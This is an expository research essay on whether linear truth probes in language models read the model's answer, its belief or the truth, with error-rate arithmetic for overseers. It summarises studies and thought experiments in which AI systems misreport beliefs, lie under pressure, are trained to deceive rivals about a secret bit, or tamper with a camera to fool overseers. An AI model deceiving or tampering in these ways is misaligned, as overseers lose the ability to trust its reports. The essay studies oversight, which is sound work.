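# Model belief versus ground truth in probe-based oversight of language models

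## What a probe reads: the model's answer, its belief or the truth

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through dozens of layers and then predicts the next piece of text. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes activations as input and sorts them by some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. AI safety researchers are interested in truth probes because an overseer, the person or system deciding whether to trust a model's answer, often can't check the answer directly. Probing the model's activations might give the overseer further evidence about whether the answer is true.

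A "truth probe" may track what the model is about to answer, what the model treats as true, or what is actually true. Whether the probe provides information beyond the model's own answer depends on which of these it tracks. The three usually agree on easy questions, so they are easy to confuse.

### How a probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. They found that a linear classifier could separate the network's categories increasingly well at deeper layers. They already knew the right categories and wanted to learn about the network, whereas an overseer wants to use the network to learn about the world.

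In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe using yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They balanced the set so that "yes" was right as often as "no", because otherwise a probe could do well just by recognising the word "yes". They gave Google's Gemma 3 model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer word in every layer. Supplying both answers let them see how the model represents the wrong answer as well as the one it would have chosen. They fitted the probe on nine tenths of the questions and used the remaining tenth, posed under several different prompts, to help choose the layer.

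Fitting the probe is ordinary statistics. The probe multiplies each entry of *h*, the activations at one position, by a weight, then adds up the products and a bias, *b*. This gives the score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is the vector of weights. The sigmoid function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression searches for the *w* and *b* that push *p* towards 1 for statements labelled true and towards 0 for statements labelled false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, also tried a simpler method, in which *w* is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

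This example uses illustrative numbers and vectors with only three entries, whereas a real model's have thousands. Let *w* = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) and *b* = −1.5. For a statement with activations (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the products are 1.6, 0.4 and 0.5, which sum to 2.5. Adding *b* gives a score of 1.0, so *p* is about 0.73. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe classifies the statement as true. Another statement, with activations (0.5, 1.0, 0.2), scores −1.3, so *p* is about 0.21 and the probe classifies it as false.

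Training fits the probe's outputs to the labels and doesn't tie them to the model's own degree of confidence, so an output of 0.73 doesn't mean the model is 73 per cent sure. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also stresses this distinction.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) looks for errors by applying a separate logistic regression to each layer. It deliberately uses linear probes because they succeed only if a flat boundary separates the two classes in the space of activations. A more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself, in which case its success would be weaker evidence about the model.

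Researchers mostly compare probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose, again for illustration, that three true statements score 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5, and two false ones score 0.3 and −1.3. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones, so its scores carry information but have the wrong sign.

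A probe's AUROC depends on the labels used to compute it, so the same scores can have very different AUROCs against the truth and against the model's answers. On yes/no questions that the model always answers incorrectly, a probe with an AUROC of 1 against the truth has an AUROC of 0 against the model's answers.

### One claim, four combinations

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The ground truth is Canberra, whatever the model says or believes. The model may believe the capital is Canberra or Sydney, and its answer may match or contradict that belief.

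| The model's belief | The model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | True belief, faithful answer |
| Canberra | Sydney | Misreport, and false |
| Sydney | Sydney | Honest mistake |
| Sydney | Canberra | Misreport that happens to be true |

A misreport is an output that contradicts the model's own belief, and a deception is an intentional misreport. An honest mistake is a false output that matches a false belief. Checking answers against the facts doesn't measure honesty, because a misreport can happen to be true. For example, a model that was wrong about Australian geography and tried to mislead a user about it would pass the check if its answer happened to be true.

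Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, draw the same distinction between truthfulness (saying what is true) and honesty (saying what one believes to be true), and illustrate it with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. This is an honest mistake that nobody in his position could have avoided, because he lacked the information to correct it. Another referee overrules a correct call because he is convinced that his linesmen, who are in fact perfectly reliable, have taken bribes. He is also honest and wrong, but he had all the information he needed. If he had kept his suspicions to himself and announced the linesmen's call to avoid a row, he would have been truthful but dishonest.

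The accuracy of models' beliefs and their honesty in reporting them can move in opposite directions. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models under pressure to state falsehoods and compared their answers with those they gave when asked neutrally. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with the accuracy of beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). These figures are weak evidence of how often models misreport their beliefs in everyday use today, because the prompts were built to provoke lies and the models date from early 2025 or before.

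On the Australian question, a probe that reads the model's output repeats its answer, so the overseer gains nothing. A probe that reads the model's belief exposes a false answer given by a model that believes the true one. But it matches the wrong answer when the model is honestly mistaken, and it casts doubt on a true answer that the model gave against its own belief. Only a probe that reads the truth indicates Canberra every time. To do so for an honest mistake, it would need some trace of the right answer in the activations of a model that believes the wrong one.

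Ordinary training doesn't settle which of the three a probe has learnt. Mallen and colleagues note that, in their own set-up, a probe fitted on contexts where the model answers correctly could find either the correct answer or "what the model will output". Lu (2026) makes a similar point in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* about correctness and the model's verdict on its own answers, which usually coincide. The labels also come from people. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* gives the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which anyone with a map can label as false without learning how the model would label it. A probe could therefore be highly accurate on such data whichever of the three it had learnt.

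### Measuring belief

Here, "belief" means what a model treats as true across contexts. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. Three kinds of behaviour give evidence of a belief.

The most direct evidence of a model's belief is what it answers when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. Ren and colleagues ask the same neutral question three times, add two indirect questions when the claim is a yes/no matter, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict or show no knowledge. Self-judgement, the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether its own answer is correct, is further evidence. The most demanding test is whether the model uses the claim in other tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on false claims, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), and then asked for code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's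 maintenance budget. A model that had only learnt to recite the claim would be unlikely to use it in the code.

Slocum and colleagues also count a claim as more deeply believed if a linear probe shows that the model's activations for it resemble those for true statements. That is reasonable for their purpose, but using a probe's reading as evidence of what the model believes would be circular here, because the question is whether probes read belief.

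A serious objection to the whole scheme is that models may have no stable beliefs to read. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that attributing beliefs to current models is difficult at best and possibly underdetermined, meaning that no fact settles what a model believes. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get it to drop the claim. They lean towards the view that the prompt had changed what the model believed, rather than that the model was misreporting its identity. When the same models played more obviously fictional parts, one sentence inviting them to stop roleplaying almost always worked. An overseer who measures a model's belief in a calm setting and assumes it holds under pressure could therefore mistake a changed belief for a lie. Asking again under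 the same pressure would not solve this, because a model that is lying will presumably keep lying when asked about it.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect in activations. When they replayed conversations in which a model comes to claim consciousness or divinity, the representations of questions on the conversation's topic flipped along the direction their probe used for factuality, while those of basic science facts stayed roughly where they were. The belief may have changed, or the direction may have stopped tracking it, and this result alone isn't enough to tell which. The researchers suggest that the model may be taking on a role cued by the conversation.

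Still, the objection seems to show that models' beliefs vary in stability more than that models have no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four tests for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains and use. They treat coherence and uniformity as matters of degree, and argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the stability of beliefs in 12 models. On a scale where higher means more stable, the median model averaged 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for what medicines treat. Among beliefs held with equal probability, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83 per cent of the combinations of model and domain.

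The distinction between a model's answer, its belief and the truth applies more clearly to the capital of Australia than to a drug's indications. Slocum and colleagues found a case where it hardly applies. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The model may have no single belief about such a claim for a probe to read, and it makes little sense to call either answer a misreport. It is sensible to record such cases separately, as Ren and colleagues do.

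### The diamond and the camera

The case for looking inside a model owes much to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the footage. Some sequences produce excellent footage because someone has tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake.

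Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted the camera's output after the camera stopped showing the room. Adding cameras would help for a time, but they doubt that this would keep working against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They would rather train a "reporter", an added component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A probe is about the simplest possible reporter.

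People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand, and two very different reporters fit those scenes equally well. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, so it gives the wrong answer whenever the footage misleads people. If the human labels contain any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Human opinion is therefore a fourth thing a probe might read by accident, along with the model's output, its belief and the truth.

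The thought experiment assumes that the predictor is right. The diamond is gone, the predictor internally represents it as gone, and only the footage is misleading. Reading the predictor's belief is then as good as reading the truth. But if the predictor itself had mistaken a good fake for the diamond, a perfectly honest reporter would confirm that the diamond is safe.

Mallen and colleagues take up the same problem for language models. They write that a probing method can help even when it is no more accurate than the other available sources, provided that its errors are decorrelated from theirs. They name model outputs and human annotators as the other sources. For the same reason, a second thermometer of another make can be worth having even if it is no more accurate on average, whereas one from the same faulty batch would add little because it would probably share the first one's errors.

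But model outputs can be wrong because of misreports or honest mistakes, and Mallen and colleagues' phrase "decorrelated from model outputs" leaves open whether an overseer needs a probe that is independent from misreports, from mistakes or from both. Here, a probe is independent from misreports if its errors don't correlate with cases where the output differs from the model's belief, and independent from mistakes if its errors don't correlate with cases where the belief differs from the truth. A probe that reads belief perfectly is independent from misreports but not at all from mistakes. Its errors will look decorrelated from the model's outputs if the model mostly misreports, but will be nearly the same as the model's errors if the model mostly makes honest mistakes. Mallen and colleagues tested their probes on models trained to answer falsely when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt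 and correctly for "Alice", so the false outputs they studied were much closer to misreports than to honest mistakes.

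## Working out which errors the probe must not share

An overseer who accepts a model's answer because a probe agrees with it is relying on the two seldom being wrong together. Their separate error rates don't determine how often that happens. If a model and a probe are each right on 90 per cent of questions, the probe might catch every false answer the model gives or none of them. Mallen and colleagues ask for a probe whose errors are decorrelated from the model's outputs, which means the two should be wrong together on few questions. A probe that reads the model's belief can remove only some of these shared errors.

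### Counting the errors

This analysis uses a set of yes-or-no claims whose answers the overseer already knows. For each claim, *O* is 1 if the model's output is wrong and 0 if it is right. Likewise, *B* is 1 if the model's belief is wrong, and *R* is 1 if the probe's reading is wrong, and each is 0 otherwise. Because there are only two possible answers, *O* = *B* when the model reports its belief faithfully, and *O* = 1 − *B* when it misreports.

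Write *q* for the share of claims on which the output is wrong, *r* for the share on which the probe is wrong, and *j* for the share on which both are wrong. The output and the probe agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement rate = 1 − *q* − *r* + 2*j*

The wrong answers among the agreed ones are exactly the joint errors, which gives:

error after agreement = *j* / (1 − *q* − *r* + 2*j*)

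The correlation between the errors compares *j* with *q* × *r*, the joint error rate that independence would produce:

correlation = (*j* − *qr*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*) × *r*(1 − *r*))

The correlation between the output's errors and the probe's errors is 0 if they are independent, +1 if both are wrong on exactly the same claims, and −1 if each is wrong exactly where the other is right.

### A thousand claims

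The numbers in this example and its variations below are illustrative. Of a model's beliefs about 1,000 yes-or-no claims, 900 are true and 100 are false. The model gives answers that contradict its beliefs on a random 10 per cent of each group. The probe reads the model's beliefs perfectly, so it is wrong about whether a claim is true only on the 100 claims where the model's belief is false.

| Model's belief | Model's report | Claims | Output | Probe |
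|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Faithful | 810 | Right | Right |
| True | Misreport | 90 | Wrong | Right |
| False | Faithful | 90 | Wrong | Wrong |
| False | Misreport | 10 | Right | Wrong |

The outputs are wrong on 180 claims, of which 90 are misreports and 90 are honest mistakes. The probe disagrees with the output on all 90 misreports and on ten claims that the output gets right. They agree on the remaining 900 claims, including the 90 honest mistakes, so the error rate among claims where they agree is 10 per cent.

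That improves on 18 per cent, but all of the improvement comes from catching misreports. The probe agrees with the output on all 90 honest mistakes. The probe alone is wrong on 100 claims in 1,000, the same 10 per cent, so an overseer who has its reading gains nothing by learning that the output matches it.

Suppose the overseer knows only the two error rates, 18 and 10 per cent, and treats the output and the probe as independent. The overseer would then expect both to be wrong on 0.18 × 0.10 = 1.8 per cent of claims and both to be right on 0.82 × 0.90 = 73.8 per cent. They would agree on 75.6 per cent, and the error rate when they agree would be 1.8/75.6, or about 2.4 per cent. The true rate is more than four times that, because both are wrong on 90 claims instead of 18.

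The correlation between the output's errors and the probe's is (0.09 − 0.018)/√(0.18 × 0.82 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.62. This figure combines two groups of claims with opposite correlations. The correlation is +1 among the 900 faithful reports, where the output and the probe are wrong on the same 90 claims, and −1 among the 100 misreports, where each is wrong exactly where the other is right.

### What agreement proves

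The same two error rates are compatible with very different amounts of overlap.

| Assumption about the errors | Joint errors | Agreements | Error after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 0 | 720 | 0% |
| Independent | 18 | 756 | 2.4% |
| Probe reads belief, misreports random | 90 | 900 | 10% |
| Wrong together as often as possible | 100 | 920 | 10.9% |

A probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly is close to the worst case in the table. An overseer who measured only the probe's accuracy could not know this.

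The number of agreements does offer a clue. On new claims, the overseer can count agreements without knowing the truth, and 900 is far more than the 756 that independence predicts. But it would be a mistake to read the agreement rate as an accuracy rate. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a formula connecting the two, which in the present notation is:

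output accuracy = agreement rate + *r* − 2*j*

Here that comes to 0.90 + 0.10 − 0.18 = 0.82. The agreement rate equals the accuracy only if the probe's error rate is twice the joint error rate *j*. Otherwise the overseer needs to know *j*, which requires claims with known answers.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) states the usual independence assumption, which is that among true claims, and separately among false ones, an error by one classifier doesn't change the chance of an error by another. The paper suggests that this may nearly hold for advisers who haven't communicated, or for algorithms that use independent sources of information. A probe that takes the model's own activations as input is unlikely to satisfy the assumption.

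Even this condition doesn't justify multiplying the overall error rates. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises earlier work for treating the two kinds of independence as the same. Suppose half the claims are true, and two sources each wrongly say "yes" to 30 per cent of the false claims and wrongly say "no" to 6 per cent of the true ones. Each is wrong on 18 per cent overall. If their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on about 47 claims in 1,000, while multiplying the overall rates predicts about 32. A shared tendency to say "yes" is enough to produce the difference. Some of the correlation between a probe and an output may therefore have nothing to do with belief, so it is worth calculating the errors separately for true and false claims before attributing the correlation to the model's mistakes.

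### Why misreports alone make a poor test

Researchers have good reason to test lie detectors on misreports, but they first need to establish what the model believes, as *Did you lie?* (2026) points out. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asks the model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, and discards the question if the answer disagrees with the facts. It then has the model play a character who holds the opposite view, and checks whether probes recover the default answer. The filter suits this test because the aim is to find out whether a detector can recover something the model knows and is contradicting.

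The same filter would remove all 100 false beliefs from the thousand claims. Belief and truth match on the remaining 900, so a perfect belief-reader and a perfect truth-reader would both score 100 per cent. The score would not reveal that the belief-reader accepts 90 honest mistakes among the removed claims.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) filters for stability instead of accuracy. In one of its evaluations, the researchers keep a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only if the model picks the same letter in all ten neutral attempts. They then add a hint that pushes the model towards another letter. A question that the model answers with the same wrong letter all ten times would pass this filter. The labels record whether the model departed from its belief, which is appropriate for a lie detector, so a probe is scored as correct when it classifies the stable wrong answer as honest. An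 overseer who wants the truth would need that answer to be labeled as wrong.

Truth labels wouldn't be enough either if the test set still contained only misreports. On the 100 misreports in the example, the probe is right 90 times and the output ten times. An evaluator who saw only these would find a correlation of −1 between their errors, which looks even better than independence. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) generalises the AUROC reversal described earlier: a probe's AUROCs against the true answers and against their opposites always add up to one. A probe can therefore beat the output by a wide margin on misreports and still share all of its honest mistakes. To find shared mistakes, the test set has to include false beliefs that the model reports faithfully, with correct answers from a source other than the model.

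### When the model rarely misreports

Let *f* be the share of the model's beliefs that are false and *m* the share of claims on which it misreports its belief, with misreports occurring at random. The output is wrong when the model faithfully reports a false belief or misreports a true one, so its error rate is *q* = *f* + *m* − 2*fm*. A probe that reads beliefs perfectly agrees with the output on a share 1 − *m* of the claims, and both are wrong on a share *f*(1 − *m*). The error rate among claims where they agree is therefore *f*(1 − *m*)/(1 − *m*) = *f*, regardless of the misreport rate.

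The next table keeps *f* at 10 per cent and lets the misreport rate fall.

| Misreport rate | Output error | Agreement rate | Error after agreement | Estimate assuming independence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 80% | 10% | 3.8% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 18% | 90% | 10% | 2.4% | 0.62 |
| 5% | 14% | 95% | 10% | 1.8% | 0.78 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 99% | 10% | 1.3% | 0.95 |
| 0% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 1.2% | 1.00 |

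As the model becomes more honest, the probe agrees with it more often and the estimate that assumes independence becomes more reassuring, but the actual error rate after agreement stays at 10 per cent. With a misreport rate of 10 per cent, the probe agrees with 99 per cent of the right outputs and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, so agreement is decent evidence that an output is right. With a misreport rate of 1 per cent, it agrees with nearly all the right outputs and 92 per cent of the wrong ones. With no misreports, it agrees with every output, so agreement carries no information about whether an output is right.

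An overseer can't tell from the output's error rate how much a belief-reader will help. The 18 per cent error rate in the main example could also come from a model that has only true beliefs but misreports them on 18 per cent of claims, or from one that always reports its beliefs accurately but has false beliefs about 18 per cent of claims. A perfect belief-reader would expose every false output from the first model and none from the second.

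### A probe that misreads belief

Real probes also make their own errors. Suppose that, in the example of the thousand claims with 10 per cent misreported, the probe misreads the model's belief on a random 10 per cent of claims, regardless of whether the belief is true or the model reports it faithfully.

The probe is now wrong on 180 claims. On 90 of them it misreads a true belief, which is probe noise, and on the other 90 it correctly reads a false belief, which is an inherited mistake. (It also misreads ten false beliefs and so gives the right answer by luck.) The output and the probe agree on 820 claims and are both wrong on 90 of them, so the error rate after agreement is about 11 per cent. Of these joint errors, 81 are honest mistakes, where the model reports a false belief and the probe reads that belief correctly. The other nine are true beliefs that the model misreported and the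 probe happened to misread.

Adding random noise to a perfect belief-reader lowers the correlation between its errors and the output's from 0.62 to 0.39. The noisy probe looks more independent, although it is less accurate and its agreement with the output is slightly weaker evidence that the output is correct. The noise adds errors that the output doesn't share, but it doesn't help the probe recognise a mistake.

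A better check is to look only at faithful reports and compare how often the probe disagrees with right answers and with wrong ones. The noisy probe disagrees with 81 of the 810 right answers and nine of the 90 wrong ones, or 10 per cent in each case, so its disagreement does not help find honest mistakes. A probe that was partly independent of the model's mistakes would disagree more often with the wrong answers.

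Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that ran 27 such versions on a million test cases. The versions failed together more often than independence would allow. A model by Eckhardt and Lee explains why this can happen even when the teams really do work independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so learning that one version has failed is evidence that the input was hard, which raises the chance that another version failed too. If θ is the chance of failure on a given input, the chance that two versions both fail on a random input is:

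joint failure = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

This formula fits the noisy probe exactly. The model's false beliefs correspond to the hard inputs. The output and the probe each depart from belief at random on 10 per cent of claims, so each has a 0.1 chance of being wrong where the belief is true and a 0.9 chance where it is false. The mean of θ is 0.18 and its variance is 0.0576. The joint error rate is therefore 0.0324 + 0.0576 = 0.09, which matches the 90 claims counted above. If the errors were independent, there would be about 32 joint errors. The other 58 occur because the output and the probe depend on the same beliefs.

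A probe that is also wrong on 18 per cent of claims, but whose errors are independent of the output's, would agree with the output on about 705 claims, and about 4.6 per cent of those answers would be wrong. Its agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement from a perfect belief-reader, though the overseer has more disagreements to investigate.

### The belief-error floor

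If a model's beliefs are wrong at a rate *f* and a probe misreads them at random at a rate *n*, the probe's error rate is *f* + *n*(1 − 2*f*). As long as the beliefs are right more often than wrong, this rate is lowest when *n* is zero, where it equals *f*. Better training data or a better choice of layer may reduce *n*, but neither changes *f* if the probe is still reading belief. A probe that reads belief perfectly avoids the errors that come from the model misreporting its beliefs, but it still repeats the model's false beliefs.

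Adding more probes of the same kind doesn't lower the floor on the error rate. If three probes each misread belief 10 per cent of the time, independently, and the overseer takes a majority vote, the error rate falls from 18 to about 12.2 per cent. With five probes it falls to about 10.7 per cent, and as more are added it approaches 10 per cent. In practice the gains would probably be smaller, since probes fitted to the same activations are likely to misread some of the same claims.

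Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, prove the corresponding result for juries. In the classical jury theorem, each juror is right more often than not and errs independently given the facts, so the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List assume that jurors err independently given a shared body of evidence, and that each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority then approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime, adding jurors only makes the court more confident in the wrong verdict. Probes that read a model's belief share that belief in the same way that these jurors share evidence.

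The floor is an average over all the claims, so it may not apply to the ones an overseer cares most about. A model could be right on 99 per cent of routine claims and much less reliable on contested ones. The agreed claims can also differ from the rest if misreports aren't random. If all 100 misreports in the example fell on true beliefs, 100 of the 900 agreed answers would be wrong, or about 11 per cent. If they all fell on the 100 false beliefs, every output, and therefore every agreed answer, would be right. In this unusual case, the output carries information about the truth that the belief lacks, and the overseer would do better to ignore the probe.

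To get below the floor, the overseer needs a source of information whose errors don't simply follow the model's beliefs. This could be a trace of the right answer elsewhere in the activations, if one exists, or evidence from outside the model. However, even another company's model may share some of the same mistakes.

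## Choosing the target and the training labels

A probe that reads the model's belief can't have an error rate below the belief-error floor, which seems a good reason to target truth instead. Some researchers still want a reporter or probe to give the model's belief, for reasons worth taking seriously. Whichever target an overseer prefers, the training labels have to distinguish it from other targets, but ordinary labels often fit several equally well.

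### The case for belief

The direct translator that Christiano and colleagues hope for would report what the predictor believes. To distinguish it precisely from the human simulator, they suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and their dependencies that gives the probability of each variable's values based on the evidence. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, such as inside the vault or in a robber's pack. The direct translator finds where the predictor places the diamond and converts that location into one of the person's values. The human simulator uses only the person's net and infers its values from the actions and the footage.

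*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* counts an answer as a failure only if it is plainly wrong and the model knows it is wrong, so an honest mistake isn't a failure. Training on correct labels can even penalize the reporter the paper wants, a direct translator that reports what the predictor believes. If a person stages tampering that also fools the predictor, and then labels the scene correctly, training penalizes the direct translator for accurately reporting the predictor's false belief.

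Friedl and colleagues give honesty a formal definition. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if, for every other possible value *ŷ*,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the agent observes)

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. One of their examples is an AI that receives readings for temperature, rain and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. If its model makes sunshine 70 per cent likely (an illustrative figure), "sunny" is the honest answer even if the day was overcast. They prefer honesty as a goal because any agent can achieve it, whereas no agent with limited knowledge can always be truthful.

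They also prove that the two goals can coincide. In suitable environments, if an agent is in a position to guess a variable correctly, then above some level of capability its best guesses are always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This is encouraging for anyone who aims at belief, but it assumes that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes and divides the world into the same variables as its developers. An overseer also can't use the result to determine whether a particular model has passed the threshold on a particular question.

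Collin Burns, who helped invent a label-free probing method described below, makes a more ambitious case. Suppose a language model learns to predict news articles from their publication dates, and becomes good enough to predict future articles. It would then contain information that nobody has. Training it on human judgements of truth wouldn't bring this information out, because people can't assess the relevant claims. Burns would rather find the model's beliefs in its activations without using human labels.

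Burns's argument depends on several hypotheses. Representing whether a passage is true should help a model predict text, since true passages tend to continue with more true statements. Truth also has a logical structure, in that a claim and its negation can't both be true. Few other features of text share this structure, so searching for it should produce a short list, perhaps just "what the model believes" and "what a human would say". Burns suggests telling these apart with questions beyond human knowledge, on which the human feature should stay near 50/50 while the belief feature gives a confident answer.

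Burns offers this as a sketch and doesn't claim that existing experiments establish it. A model might store knowledge in a form that it never connects to sentences, in which case there would be no such feature to find. The last step also seems weak, because people are often confidently wrong about questions they can't answer, and both features would look confident on those questions. Even if the method found the model's beliefs, those beliefs could be wrong.

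### The case for truth

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) reach the opposite conclusion, favoring truthfulness over honesty as the standard for AI systems. They are writing about what these systems say, but their reasons also apply to probes. A statement's truthfulness can be checked by comparing it with the world, while checking its honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and they consider it less clear what that means. They also think truthfulness is the more demanding standard, because a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, while an honest one may be wrong about a great deal.

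They also worry about "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system for stating a falsehood but penalises it for dishonesty, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. A belief-reading probe can catch a misreport, but it would miss this error because the system would believe what it said. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with false claims suggest that training can at least partly shift a model's beliefs.

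Truth is also a difficult target. Evans and colleagues accept that nobody fully knows what is true, that any way of judging truth will make errors, and that political interests might capture whoever judges it. They therefore propose a weaker standard, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that contemporary systems should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

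Belief is the more realistic target for a probe, since a model's activations can be expected to carry information about what the model treats as true, but the overseer then needs another way to deal with the model's mistakes. Targeting truth requires true labels for questions like the ones that matter, and the activations may not contain the information the probe needs. Either choice can be sensible, but training a probe on true labels does not guarantee that it reads truth.

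### When the labels fit more than one target

Logistic regression fits a probe using only activations and labels. If belief and truth match on every training claim, the labels for "the model believes this" are identical to those for "this is true", so fitting a belief probe is the same calculation as fitting a truth probe and gives the same weights. The labels therefore don't determine whether the probe follows belief or truth on claims where the two differ.

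Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two entries of the activations matter. The first is 3 when the model believes a claim and −3 when it disbelieves it. The second is a fainter trace of the truth, at 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones. When belief and truth agree, the activations are either (3, 1) or (−3, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0), which uses only the belief entry, separates these perfectly, and so does one with weights (0, 1), which uses only the truth entry. Logistic regression trained on these claims, with the usual penalty on large weights, would give weights proportional to (3, 1). For a false claim that the model believes, the activations are (3, −1) and the score is proportional to 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8. The probe therefore classifies the claim as true, because belief is the stronger signal.

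Conflict cases, where the model's belief differs from the truth, affect which of the two a probe learns to track. Suppose a claim has an activation of 3 in the belief entry and −1 in the truth entry. If the claim is labelled "false", a probe can fit all the data only by giving the truth entry more than three times the weight of the belief entry. If it is labelled with the model's belief instead, the belief entry has to contribute more to the probe's output than the truth entry. Training only on questions the model answers correctly removes every conflict case. The test set also needs conflict cases that weren't used in training, because a real probe has thousands of weights and can memorise a few hundred exceptions without learning anything that applies to new ones.

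Jayabahu studied a version of this problem called "perfect aliasing", in which two candidate labels agree on all the training data. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival.

| Who is asking | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

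In conversations with allies, the prescribed answer matches the secret bit, so a probe trained only on these conversations can't learn from its labels which of the two to read. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the reverse of the bit, so the two readings give opposite results. Each prompt also assigns new letters to the two values so that a probe can't succeed just by recognising which letter the model is about to print.

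Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it gave rivals a false answer about a secret bit every time. Probes fitted to the final layer on ally conversations alone ranked the true answers almost perfectly backwards when tested on rival conversations, with an average AUROC of 0.006 across three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still recover the truth, though someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had learnt to hide it.

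The mixed probes couldn't have done this with a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, because the secret bit equals the prescribed answer when the speaker is an ally and the opposite when the speaker is a rival. They must have used some other information about the bit.

But perfect aliasing doesn't always lead to the wrong reading, because the labels fit both the right and the wrong reading. In two other models in the study, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes fitted only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969.

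Ordinary validation won't show what a probe has learned to track. Jayabahu gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B several differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For each wording, he compared a new probe with one reused from a reference prompt. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same set of rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused one scored 0.986.

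The mixed probes in this experiment had about twice as many training examples as the ally probes, so the separated labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the secret bit outright, so the probes may just be reading a copy the model retained. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In that version, a mixed probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas probes could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is some evidence against simple copying, though none of the models reliably deceived rivals there.

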